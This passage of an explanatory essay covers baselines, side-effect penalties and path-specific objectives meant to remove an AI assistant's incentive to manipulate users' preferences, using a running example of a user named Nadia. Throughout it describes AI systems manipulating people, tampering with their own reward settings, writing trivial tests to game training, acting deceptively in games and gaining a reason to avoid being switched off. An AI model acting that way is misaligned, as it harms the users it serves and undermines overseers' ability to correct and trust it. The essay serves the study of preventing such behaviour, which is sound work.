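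The stepwise baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, removes the agent's reason for offsetting. It penalizes the agent once for each change, when the agent makes it, and later comparisons start from the result. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, with every measure, this baseline kept the agent from stealing the sushi and from returning the vase. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it because it doesn't penalize an agent repeatedly for one action or penalize an agent that does nothing.

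The assistant receives a penalty of 0.05 for each of its four pushes on Nadia, or 0.20 in all, which equals the attributed shift in December. It receives no penalty for the 0.10 she moved on her own, and it has no reason to push her back in month 13. However, this baseline has the same weakness as restarting the comparison every month, because by January it takes 0.70 as Nadia's starting point.

This also means that lasting influence is penalized less than temporary influence. If the effects of the pushes wore off, as the extra shift after chatbot conversations did in the study by Rahman and colleagues, the assistant would need new pushes to keep Nadia at 0.70 and would be penalized for each one, whereas it would be penalized only once for changing her mind permanently.

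### Silence in a crisis

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues object that an AI driving on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that if doing nothing on a winding road would lead to a crash, an agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Suppose Nadia's partner leaves, and late that night she writes to her assistant that she doesn't want to see anyone again. If the assistant doesn't reply, she will avoid her friends for months, so the baseline is that she wants to be left alone. An assistant that persuaded her to ring her sister would be penalized for moving her away from that baseline, while one that made a cruel remark would not be penalized if it left her just as withdrawn as silence would have.

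The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which imagines the assistant falling silent at every moment. But the ordinary inaction baseline can have the same problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that a person may hand over control of a car that is already moving. Likewise, Nadia may have opened the assistant for the first time that night.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) disagree in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They say the baseline represents what happens by default, which may be bad, and that its purpose is to filter out events the agent didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that this literature uses baselines to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not as a standard of good performance.

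The second view is right for measurement. To measure how much the assistant changed Nadia that night, we should compare her with the Nadia who got no reply, however badly off she was. But a penalty also affects what the assistant does next, and in this case a baseline of silence discourages the help she needs. A designer could measure change against silence but base the penalty on a different baseline, such as a brief, kind reply that suggests people she could talk to.

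Recent work offers two other replacements for "do nothing." *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of AI agents as an insurer would, uses a "safe default" fixed in advance, the least committing action that serves the same purpose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for a baseline agent that hands every decision to a human. For the job offers, this agent could be an assistant that always asks Nadia what she thinks, which is a sensible comparison, but on the night of the crisis such an assistant would hardly be better than silence.

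### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, the baseline already includes the fall. Researchers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which are predictions of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. They compare the prediction after the agent's latest action with the prediction had it skipped that action.

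Suppose that in March, as Nadia prepares to negotiate her pay, the assistant signs her up for daily salary alerts. They don't affect her at first, but from May on they would raise the weight she gives salary by 0.10. A comparison without rollouts never detects this, because by May the alerts are part of her normal life. A comparison with rollouts adds up the predicted monthly gaps, giving later months less weight. If each month counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one, and the months' weights sum to 1, the penalty in March is 0.9² × 0.10, or 0.081.

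The negotiation ends in April, and the assistant could now cancel the alerts before they have any effect. But it has already been penalized for them, and cancelling would not reverse that penalty. If the measure counts changes in both directions, cancelling would add a further penalty of 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, because Nadia's default future now includes the alerts. With the inaction baseline, cancelling would reduce the penalty by 0.10 every month from May.

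Krakovna and colleagues gave the original version of this example in 2020. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, so it then has no reason to close it. Closing the door is clearly a good kind of offsetting.

Rollouts can also exaggerate harm when they assume that the agent does nothing after an action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the prediction, does nothing to prepare for its landing. Similarly, an assistant might need to begin a talk about Nadia's debts with bad news and then offer a plan. A rollout that ends the conversation after the bad news includes only the distress, which gives the assistant a reason never to raise the subject. Lindner and colleagues suggest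 predicting what the agent would actually do next.

### Which effects to undo

Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of offsetting by their relation to the task. Rescuing the vase was the purpose of the task, so the agent should not undo the rescue. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it afterwards. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

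In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline, combined with a reward that continues for as long as the task stays done. An agent that earns a point for every moment the vase is intact won't put it back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Second, many tasks have no moment of completion. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after the task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off.

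These objections are more serious for preferences. To stop the assistant from pushing Nadia back in month 13, its designers might reward it for every month she remains happy with the city job. It would then gain by talking her out of any later doubts, so the reward meant to prevent offsetting would cause lock-in. It would also gain by discouraging her from cancelling her subscription.

In a 2020 Alignment Forum post, Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. If Nadia's assistant earns its reward when she signs the contract, the comparison then starts from 0.70, and there is no earlier change for the assistant to undo. But Krakovna assumes that rewards are rare. If Nadia rates every reply, the baseline restarts at every reply, which is almost the same as the stepwise version.

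Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal diagram of the task. The agent should leave alone the effects of reaching the goal, but may undo its other effects. If Nadia comes to love the city because she took the job, the assistant shouldn't interfere. But if the assistant stirred up her envy of her brother to get her to apply, it should undo that. This seems the best of the three rules for preferences, though it requires knowing which changes came from the job and which from the persuasion. They also leave open how to extend it to tasks without a clear goal, which include most conversations.

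### One path or many

Small actions can have large and unpredictable effects. If the assistant moves a meeting, Nadia may have lunch with different colleagues and come to care about different things. If we compare the result with the single path she would otherwise have followed, we attribute all of this to the assistant. Lindner and colleagues warn that in such a world nearly every action appears to have large side effects, so either the agent does nothing or β is too low to prevent real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, which averages out accidents that have nothing to do with the agent. Defining the natural path as a distribution also averages them out.

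In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues argue for the reverse, which is to compare worlds in which the same chance events occur. In their example, there is a 10% chance that someone entering a room will knock over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere when the person is going to knock it over, and shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. If the agent only had to match the overall probability, it could prevent every such accident and break the vase itself equally often on other days.

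For Nadia, this means comparing her with a version of herself whose mother also fell ill in June if hers did, and didn't if hers didn't. This comparison would also detect the swapped outcomes that the 2024 definition of influence misses. Krakovna and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, where a programmer can replay the same random events. With real users, we may only be able to compare averages.

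### From vases to beliefs to preferences

Distance from a baseline doesn't show whether a change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. An assistant that minimised the total shift in Nadia's preferences might similarly make her trust her sister slightly less rather than change her taste in music a great deal.

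One response is to penalise only harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the risk of harm relative to a reference action, so harmless changes are not penalised. One of its examples is surgery for early-stage disease, which can cause complications that a less invasive treatment would have avoided. Doctors can broadly agree on what a complication is, but it is harder to say whether 0.70 is worse for Nadia than 0.50.

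It is also unclear whether talking to someone counts as a side effect. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* prices payments, emails and database changes, but not generating text. By that standard, an assistant that moved Nadia to 0.70 only by talking to her would apparently have had no side effects.

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extended the idea to what people know and believe. In their simulated kitchen, a robot cooks with utensils and dishes from two cupboards, and a person comes in later to look for utensils or dishes. An ordinary robot left everything in the nearer cupboard to save time. The person lost 7 points searching for the dishes, and a less persistent person never found them. A robot whose reward also took account of how the person would fare, given the person's beliefs, put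 everything back where the person expected it and lost 4 points by doing so.

Klassen and colleagues say that beliefs are mostly hidden, and that keeping them stable may be a mistake when the world is changing. Both points apply to preferences. But unlike a preference, a belief about a cupboard can be true or false, and the person wanted the dishes just as much whatever the robot did. The researchers could therefore judge a change of belief by a standard that the change did not affect.

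With preferences, the assistant can change that standard too. The designer decides whether a vase should be on the belt, but Nadia has her own view of how much weight she should put on income, and that view depends on what the assistant has done to her. At 0.70 she would object to being pushed back to 0.50, while at 0.50 she might have objected to being pushed up. Offsetting is also different for preferences. Putting a vase back restores its earlier position, but if the assistant talks Nadia into something and then out of it, she is not the person she would have been if it had never spoken to her, even if her weight on income is the same.

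Carroll and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that adding a person's outlook to the description of the world, as if it were another vase, doesn't solve this. The formula would then record how her outlook changes, but we would still have to decide which outlook to use to judge the result.

The problem affects even how distance is measured. Carroll and colleagues (2022) measure it as how much a user values what they got under their actual preferences, minus how much they would value it under their baseline preferences. For Nadia, the city job scores 0.65 at her actual weight of 0.70 and 0.55 at her baseline weight of 0.50, so the distance is 0.10. If she had been offered only the local job, it would score 0.49 and 0.55, and the distance would be −0.06. Her preferences have shifted equally far in both cases, but the negative distance in the second would give the assistant a bonus.

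Changing a person's preferences can also change the reward for the task. The agent at the conveyor belt gets 50 points for rescuing the vase and can't raise that number. Suppose instead that the reward for Nadia's assistant is whatever score she gives her job each month. Moving her from 0.50 to 0.70 raises the score of the city job by 0.10. With the inaction baseline and a β of 1, the penalty for the shift is 0.20 every month, which always exceeds the gain. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 0.20 once, and the total gain equals it after two months.

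A larger β only delays this. The assistant incurs the penalty once but gains reward every month she keeps the job, so for any fixed β the total gain eventually exceeds the penalty if she keeps the job long enough. Farquhar and colleagues' method removes the gain, so no penalty is needed to outweigh it.

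## Using the natural path to remove the incentive to manipulate

Farquhar and colleagues remove an AI's incentive to change a person's preferences by scoring each action as if those preferences had followed their natural path.

Suppose Nadia's assistant can find her either the local job or the city job, and can also talk up pay. The weight she puts on pay will be 0.45 at the end of the year if the assistant says nothing about it, and 0.70 if the assistant talks it up. The assistant's score is the value of the job it finds her. The table shows this score calculated with her actual weight in December and with the 0.45 she would have had if the assistant had said nothing.

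| What the assistant does | Score by her actual weight | Score by her natural weight |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the local job, says nothing about pay | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Finds the local job, talks up pay | 0.490 | 0.565 |
| Finds the city job, says nothing about pay | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Finds the city job, talks up pay | 0.650 | 0.525 |

Under the first scoring, the assistant scores highest by making her want money and then getting her the higher-paying job. Under the second, it scores highest by finding the local job, and talking up pay doesn't change its score.

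### The parts of the method

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberately acting on it. A user's preferences are delicate because designers may have no defensible ranking of them, or may think it wrong to write one down. A share price can be delicate because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

The method relies on a causal diagram, which for Nadia needs four boxes. The assistant's action has arrows to her job and her preferences. Her job has an arrow to her preferences, because well-paid colleagues may change what she wants. Her job and preferences each have an arrow to the assistant's score.

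According to *Agent Incentives* (Everitt and colleagues, 2021), an AI can have a control incentive over a box only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that box to its score. Two such chains run through Nadia's preferences, one directly from the action and one through her job. Farquhar and colleagues cut both arrows that lead into her preferences. If they cut only the direct arrow, the assistant could still gain by placing her in a job among people who talk about money.

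What remains is a *path-specific effect*, the part of an action's effect that travels along the chosen arrows while everything else stays as it would be under a default action. The assistant chooses its action *a* to

maximise E[ *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) ],

where *ā* is the default action, *Z*(*ā*) is the course her preferences would take after it, and *U* is the total score. The designers also have to assume a policy for the assistant's later actions.

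This resembles the natural-path objective that Carroll and colleagues examined in 2024, with two differences. In the calculation, the filled-in preferences determine Nadia's behaviour as well as her judgements, so the assistant gains nothing by making her apply for city jobs more eagerly. The calculation also restarts from her present preferences at every decision.

### Three ways to fill in the preferences

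Farquhar and colleagues regard a default policy as the most principled source for *Z*(*ā*). The designers choose a policy they trust, such as one that never raises the subject of pay, and simulate how Nadia's preferences would develop under it. For an assistant, this requires a good model of how conversations change people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how users' beliefs shifted in 1,035 conversations with language models. Other models' predictions of those shifts correlated with the real ones at only about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated the change.

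If simulation is impossible, designers can use a rule for how preferences usually drift, such as that Nadia's weight on income rises by 0.01 a month whatever the assistant does. The crudest option is to assume her preferences stay as they are now, which is reasonable if they would change little without the assistant.

Whichever method the designers use, the filled-in value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the assistant is choosing. Suppose they estimated her natural weight from a questionnaire she answers after talking with the assistant. The assistant could raise the estimate, and therefore the city job's score, by talking up pay, so the control incentive would return.

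A baseline can be independent of the AI's action and still be a poor one. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an earlier suggestion by Chris Olah. Taylor's rule samples two actions from the AI's policy, each independent of the other, and uses one to fill in the channel that the AI should ignore and the other for everything else. A policy is acceptable if no other policy would score better with the channel filled in this way.

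This rule accepts two opposite policies in the case of Bob and the conspiracy videos. If the AI's policy is to do nothing, the filled-in Bob has his original outlook and doesn't want the videos, so doing nothing is best. If its policy is to show the videos, the filled-in Bob is a conspiracy theorist who wants them, so showing them is best. The AI has no control incentive over Bob in either case. To rule out the second policy, the designers need a default that doesn't come from the AI's own policy.

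A mistaken baseline can still remove the incentive to manipulate. Suppose the designers forecast a natural weight of 0.60 for Nadia when the true weight is 0.45. The city job then scores 0.60 and the local job 0.52, so the assistant finds her the wrong job, but it gains nothing by persuading her to care more about pay. If the assistant were instead penalized when her weight departed from the baseline, the same error would give it a reason to push her towards 0.60.

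### Ice cream by the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is slow, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river. The agent can barge the person into the water. These are its rewards:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1, and the task ends | 1, and the task ends |
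| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10 points. The designers could prevent this by subtracting 11 points for barging, which would reduce the total to −1, but the example represents cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

If we treat the person's position as delicate, we score each plan with that position frozen at its present value. The person is on the path, so the short way achieves nothing in this calculation, even if the agent barges them aside. The agent therefore takes the long way and gets 1.

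Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes knocks the person in by accident and then deliberately takes the short way, because its next calculation starts with the person already in the river. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 if 11 is subtracted for each barge. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, since the agent responds to the world as it is without having tried to bring it about.

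For preferences, it has the same drawback as the stepwise baseline, because the assistant would then serve whatever preferences its own mistakes had produced.

### A simulated recommender

The main experiment used a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a recommender sees a sample of users and picks an article type for each. Users who click become more loyal and appear more often in later samples. The simulation also makes users more interested in whatever they see.

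Each recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Several train in parallel, and every ten steps, copies of the best replace the worst. This selection creates the incentive to manipulate because, while ordinary training improves the next prediction, selection over ten steps also favours recommenders that have made their users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues had found that adding this kind of selection produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

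Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used for selection. They calculated how well each recommender would have done if users' interests had followed the natural path, which they filled in all three ways. The default policy recommended articles at random, the drift rule slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite type at every step, and the frozen version kept the starting interests. They treated influencing loyalty as acceptable, because a recommender can earn it by giving good service.

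They ran the experiment for 2,000 steps and repeated it 100 times. All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary selection, and the default policy reduced it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy was about the same, loyalties changed at about the same rate, and the extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

But even recommenders that chose at random and never learned caused some drift in users' interests, because users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it keeps showing people the same type of article. The "natural" path from the random policy therefore already includes the influence of an AI, though one with no aim.

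*Context swapping*, an earlier remedy from Krueger and colleagues, had a similar limit. It moves each recommender to a different copy of the simulated users at every step, so the recommender rarely benefits from changes it has caused. In the new experiment, swapping slowed drift at first, mostly by slowing learning. Later, the swapped recommenders became more accurate and caused more drift.

### Influence without an incentive

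Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world *stable* if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives rough handling. Removing the incentive to manipulate makes an AI safe only if the person is stable in this sense. The simulated users were not stable, because any recommendation changed them.

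They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many sides. This is plausible for an advertisement or a single article, but less so for an assistant that someone talks to every day. Stability is also hard to prove, because one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour would refute it, and no list of harmless actions can rule that out.

The worst case is when recommendations that serve the user well also have a harmful side effect. Suppose the articles a user would find most interesting today are also the most likely to radicalise them. A recommender scored by the user's natural preferences shows those articles because the natural user would click on them. Even without an incentive to radicalise the user, it does so as reliably as a recommender that has one.

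A reply to *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives an example where the method works. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and a user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Five panda posts bring an average of 2 clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts. If the calculation leaves the user's fondness for pandas unchanged, the panda posts bring only 0.66, so the site shows cats. The reply also points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, the site will change them whichever posts it chooses.

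Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and often better, because people should be able to change their minds after hearing good arguments. With this method, the assistant gains nothing by changing Nadia's preferences or by keeping them the same, which avoids the interference that a penalty can cause.

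Armstrong and Gorman's example shows how the incentive to manipulate can remain in a less obvious form. A mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries a flashy, expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys it, although a cheaper sword is just as good. To stop this, the designers have the AI predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

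However, the defeat also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. The new skill and the inflated opinion always appear together in the AI's data, so the data can't show which one leads to the purchase. If the AI's model treats the skill as the cause, freezing the opinion changes nothing and the AI keeps choosing the opponent with the mace. Similarly, an assistant that discusses salaries teaches Nadia what jobs pay while making her care more about pay. The assistant's designers might freeze how much she cares about pay and still leave the assistant a reason to make her care more, because her knowledge of salaries predicts how much she cares so well.

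### What experiments can't determine

Farquhar and colleagues explain that, outside a simulation, experiments generally can't determine path-specific effects beyond a single step, no matter how many people take part. The difficulty arises when one event affects the score both through arrows that the method keeps and through arrows that it cuts.

Suppose the assistant can suggest that users go to a careers fair on Thursday. Of 100 users who get the suggestion, 50 meet a recruiter there and get the city job, while the other 50 take the local job. Another 100 users don't get the suggestion, and all of them take the local job, but 50 spend Thursday with a rich friend and end the year at a weight of 0.70, while the other 50 end at 0.30. What happens on Thursday therefore affects both users' jobs and users' preferences.

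To score the suggestion, we need to know both the job each person would have with it and the preferences the same person would have without it. The experiment measures these separately, so it doesn't show how they are paired. The average score is 0.63 if the people who would meet the recruiter are the same ones who would otherwise have seen the rich friend, and 0.47 if they are the ones who wouldn't have. Both cases fit the data perfectly. Not making the suggestion scores 0.55 on average, so we can't tell from the experiment whether making it is right.

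Over a single step, no such evening comes between the action and its effects, so researchers can combine the results of separate groups if the chance events affecting jobs are independent of those affecting preferences. Longer periods require further assumptions. For example, if meeting the recruiter were unrelated to meeting the friend, the average would be exactly 0.55 and the suggestion would make no difference. If such assumptions are wrong, the assistant may serve the wrong preferences, but this doesn't restore its incentive to change them as long as the estimate stays independent of its action.

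### Goals that an agent cannot choose for itself

Two earlier proposals applied the same idea to an agent's reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that collects rocks and diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user will correct the function to reward only diamonds. The agent can also reach the settings itself, and an ordinary agent changes them to reward both.

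The *counterfactual reward function* is the one the agent would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. If that policy is to go to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have corrected the reward function, so it collects diamonds. Changing the settings gains the agent nothing, because its reward depends on what would have happened if it had never touched them.

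Everitt and colleagues found two remaining problems. The agent may still have a reason to gather information about the counterfactual reward, which is usually good but could extend to interrogating the user by force. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, such as Nadia's request that her assistant stop quoting salaries late at night.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the environment that its actions can't alter. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and finds the banker's rewards easier to earn. If the parents always agree, their answer is a fact the child can't alter by choosing whom to ask. But if the mother would say banker and the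 father doctor, the child can secure the easier rewards by asking the mother.

A weaker condition, *unriggable*, requires only that the agent can't change the average of what it learns, so it still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program can choose beforehand to be rewarded when its opponent wins. The program is still rewarded for a white win half the time, so the average is unchanged, but it now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier. The 2024 definition of influence misses swapped outcomes for the same reason.

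Armstrong and colleagues show that counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write on a note in an hour. The agent can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if we instead tell it to maximise the reward someone would have written had we never switched the agent on.

They tested this in a small grid with money on one side, a stethoscope on the other and a parent in each of two squares. The banker's reward gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and each move costs 0.1. The counterfactual agent used the reward it would have learned by going straight to the mother. When both parents would have said "doctor", it went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The ordinary agent's reward was an even mixture of the two until it asked a parent, so it avoided asking and took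 the money. It scored 4.9 by that mixture but −0.1 by the doctor's reward.

When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary agent asked the father, who was nearer, and scored an average of 2.45 by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. The mother's standard was correct only because the researchers had chosen a default policy that asked her. If the default had been to ask the father, his answer would have counted as correct. The construction prevents the agent from choosing its own goal, but whoever picks the baseline still makes that choice.

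### When influence is the useful part

Training an AI to ignore its effects on a person also removes the reward for helping through those effects. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives, which leave out chosen causal effects, in two small games. In the first, a player who is weak 10% of the time can pretend to be strong to avoid an attack. Once training ignored the effect on the opponent, the player had no reason to pretend and behaved honestly.

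In the second game, a player sees a hidden number and reports it to someone who bets on it. The player scores only through the other person's bet, so after the cut every report was equally good and the player learned nothing. An alternative that rejected only deceptive policies led to honest reports. An assistant is often in the same position as this player, because much of its value lies in what it tells people. If Nadia's designers treat both her beliefs and her preferences as delicate, the assistant gets no reward for correcting a mistake about her rent.

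The closest tests on language models concern other kinds of manipulation. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to write. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, so the model gains nothing by making a later step easier. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward than the one trained the ordinary way, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

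MONA removes the control incentive over everything that happens after a step, rather than over one delicate part of the world. For Nadia's assistant, an overseer would judge in March whether a remark about salaries was likely to help her, and her satisfaction in December would not count. But the overseer's estimate must not come from observed outcomes, because the manipulation returned when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based it on the results that a frozen copy of a model achieved. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which approval depends so heavily on outcomes that the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. MONA also can't prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step, such as a flattering answer that the user immediately rates highly.

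*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a counterfactual baseline in the other direction, to protect a model from pressure from its users. Its method steers the model's internal activity towards the answer it would have given without the pressure, while still letting it respond to real evidence. The method worked in three families of models and carried over to a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers could get that baseline by running the model again without the pressure, which they can't do with Nadia.

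## Why the path cannot be observed, and how it has been simulated

Statisticians write *Y*(1) for a person's outcome with a treatment and *Y*(0) for the same person's outcome without it. Here the treatment is a year with the assistant, and the outcome is Nadia's December weight. *Y*(1) is 0.70, and *Y*(0) is the weight at the end of her natural path. The attributed shift is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but nobody can observe both terms, because Nadia lived through that year only once, with the assistant. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

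Even a perfect reading of Nadia's mind in December would reveal only *Y*(1). Researchers don't have such a reading, so they have to infer her preferences from her choices, or ask her about them and risk changing them.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Researchers can see Nadia accept a job, click on a vacancy or turn down overtime. To get from there to a weight on income, they need a *choice model*, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. A common one is the logit model, in which people usually pick the option they value more but do so less reliably when the options are close. For Nadia's two jobs, it gives

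P(city job) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the city job's score minus the local job's, or 0.8 × her weight − 0.4, and β measures how consistently she acts on her preferences.

Suppose that in many choices like this one, Nadia picks the better-paid job 75% of the time. Her weight is then about 0.77 if β is 5, but 0.64 if β is 10, and we can't tell which from her choices alone.

This matters for measuring an assistant's influence. Suppose Nadia's weight stays at 0.64 all year, but the assistant sets out each offer so clearly that she becomes more consistent, and β rises from 5 to 10. She now picks the better-paid job 75% of the time, up from 63%. Researchers who assumed that β was still 5 would wrongly conclude that her weight had risen from 0.64 to 0.77.

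Carroll and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper on recommenders that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. Existing algorithms can learn a choice model and the changes in preferences together, but only if researchers know how many hidden variables describe the person and those variables change linearly. Neither condition is likely to hold for people. Researchers can often detect a wrong choice model because it predicts choices badly. But two different sets of preferences can predict exactly the same choices, and then researchers cannot use behaviour to tell them apart.

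### Asking people what they want

The alternative is to ask people, but their answers vary even over a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 of these comparisons per session and could take part in up to five sessions, with up to three days between them. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a shuffled layout so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

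When participants repeated a comparison, they departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. If these departures were random and equally likely for everyone, two answers from the same person would differ between 11% and 32% of the time. A researcher who asked one such question in January and again in December could therefore see nearly a third of people change their answers even if nobody's preferences had changed.

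Some of the variation was probably real change. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). The change was clearest in the 153 people whose answers and models were both less stable than the median. For them, a model trained on one session usually became worse at predicting their answers as time passed. The sessions all took place within two weeks, so we can't infer from them how much people change in a year.

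Other participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest this may be because people were getting tired, or because they were working out what they thought by making the choices. In the second case, the survey helped to create the preferences it recorded. *HorizonBench* (2026) cites psychological research with a similar conclusion, that people partly construct their preferences in the situation where they need them.

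If researchers asked Nadia every month how she weighs income against free time, they would give her twelve occasions a year to think about it. If people without an assistant answered the same questions, the effect of being asked would mostly cancel out when the researchers compared the groups. But it would not cancel out if Nadia discussed each questionnaire with her assistant.

### What group data leave open

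A comparison of groups, ideally in a randomised trial, can estimate the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but not the effect on each person. Suppose that without an AI, Ana would end the year at 0.2 and Ben at 0.8, and that with one, Ana would end at 0.8 and Ben at 0.2. The AI changes each person's value by 0.6, but the pair still has one person at 0.2 and one at 0.8.

In a trial with thousands of Anas and Bens, suppose half of the people with the AI end at 0.2 and half at 0.8, and so do the people without it. The trial finds no effect, but the average distance that the AI moved people could be anything from 0 to 0.6. As with the careers fair, recruiting more people would not narrow this range, because the trial doesn't show where each person would have ended up in the other group.

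An individual estimate therefore needs a further assumption. One is that the AI preserves people's order, so that whoever would have had the highest weight without it also has the highest weight with it. In this example, that implies nobody moved, which is wrong for everyone. Another is that the AI moves everyone by the same amount. Data can sometimes refute this, for example if weights vary more among people with the AI than among people without it, but here the assumption fits the data perfectly even though it is just as wrong.

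A more promising assumption is that people who were alike at the start would have ended up alike. If the Anas and Bens had given different answers in January, researchers could compare Anas who had the AI with Anas who did not, and find the shift of 0.6. But this works only as well as the January answers predict people's natural paths. If people without an assistant who were just like Nadia in January end the year anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, that range is her baseline, and we can't say where in it she would have been.

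Researchers can also write down a complete causal model, like the earlier equations for Nadia's workload. Those equations gave a single baseline of 0.50, but only because they assumed that everyone reacts the same way to a heavy workload.

### Learning how preferences change

Carroll and colleagues tried to learn such a model from data in 2022. They first had to decide what counts as a natural change in preferences. Their ideal was an "omniscient" user who could directly access and take in all content, and whose preferences would therefore develop without a recommender's small and biased selection. No such user exists, so they substituted a recommender that shows content at random, and treated the preferences people would develop while using it as natural.

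Their method starts from records of what a recommender showed each user and what the user picked. These records don't include preferences, so a neural network estimates each user's present preferences from the user's history, as probabilities. An assumed choice model turns these into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the real picks.

To forecast how a new recommender would affect someone, the researchers let it choose the next set of items to show. They then draw the person's choice from the network's prediction, add the items and the choice to the history, and repeat. Many such runs produce a spread of possible preference paths.

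This procedure starts from the user's present state, which earlier recommendations have already influenced. To get a baseline that starts at first use, the researchers trained a second network to estimate a user's original preferences from later picks, and a third to project those preferences forward under a different recommender. The projections were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts. They also rest on the assumption that a user's original preferences capture everything relevant about that user. If Nadia and a colleague both started at 0.40, they would get the same baseline, even if the colleague was about to have a child.

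### A penalty made of three judgements

The researchers then trained recommenders that lose points for shifting preferences. If *V* is the value of the items a user picked, judged by a given set of preferences, the distance described earlier is

*D* = *V*(actual) − *V*(baseline).

They used two baselines, the user's starting preferences and the natural ones. If the penalties have weights ν₁ and ν₂, the recommender's total score is

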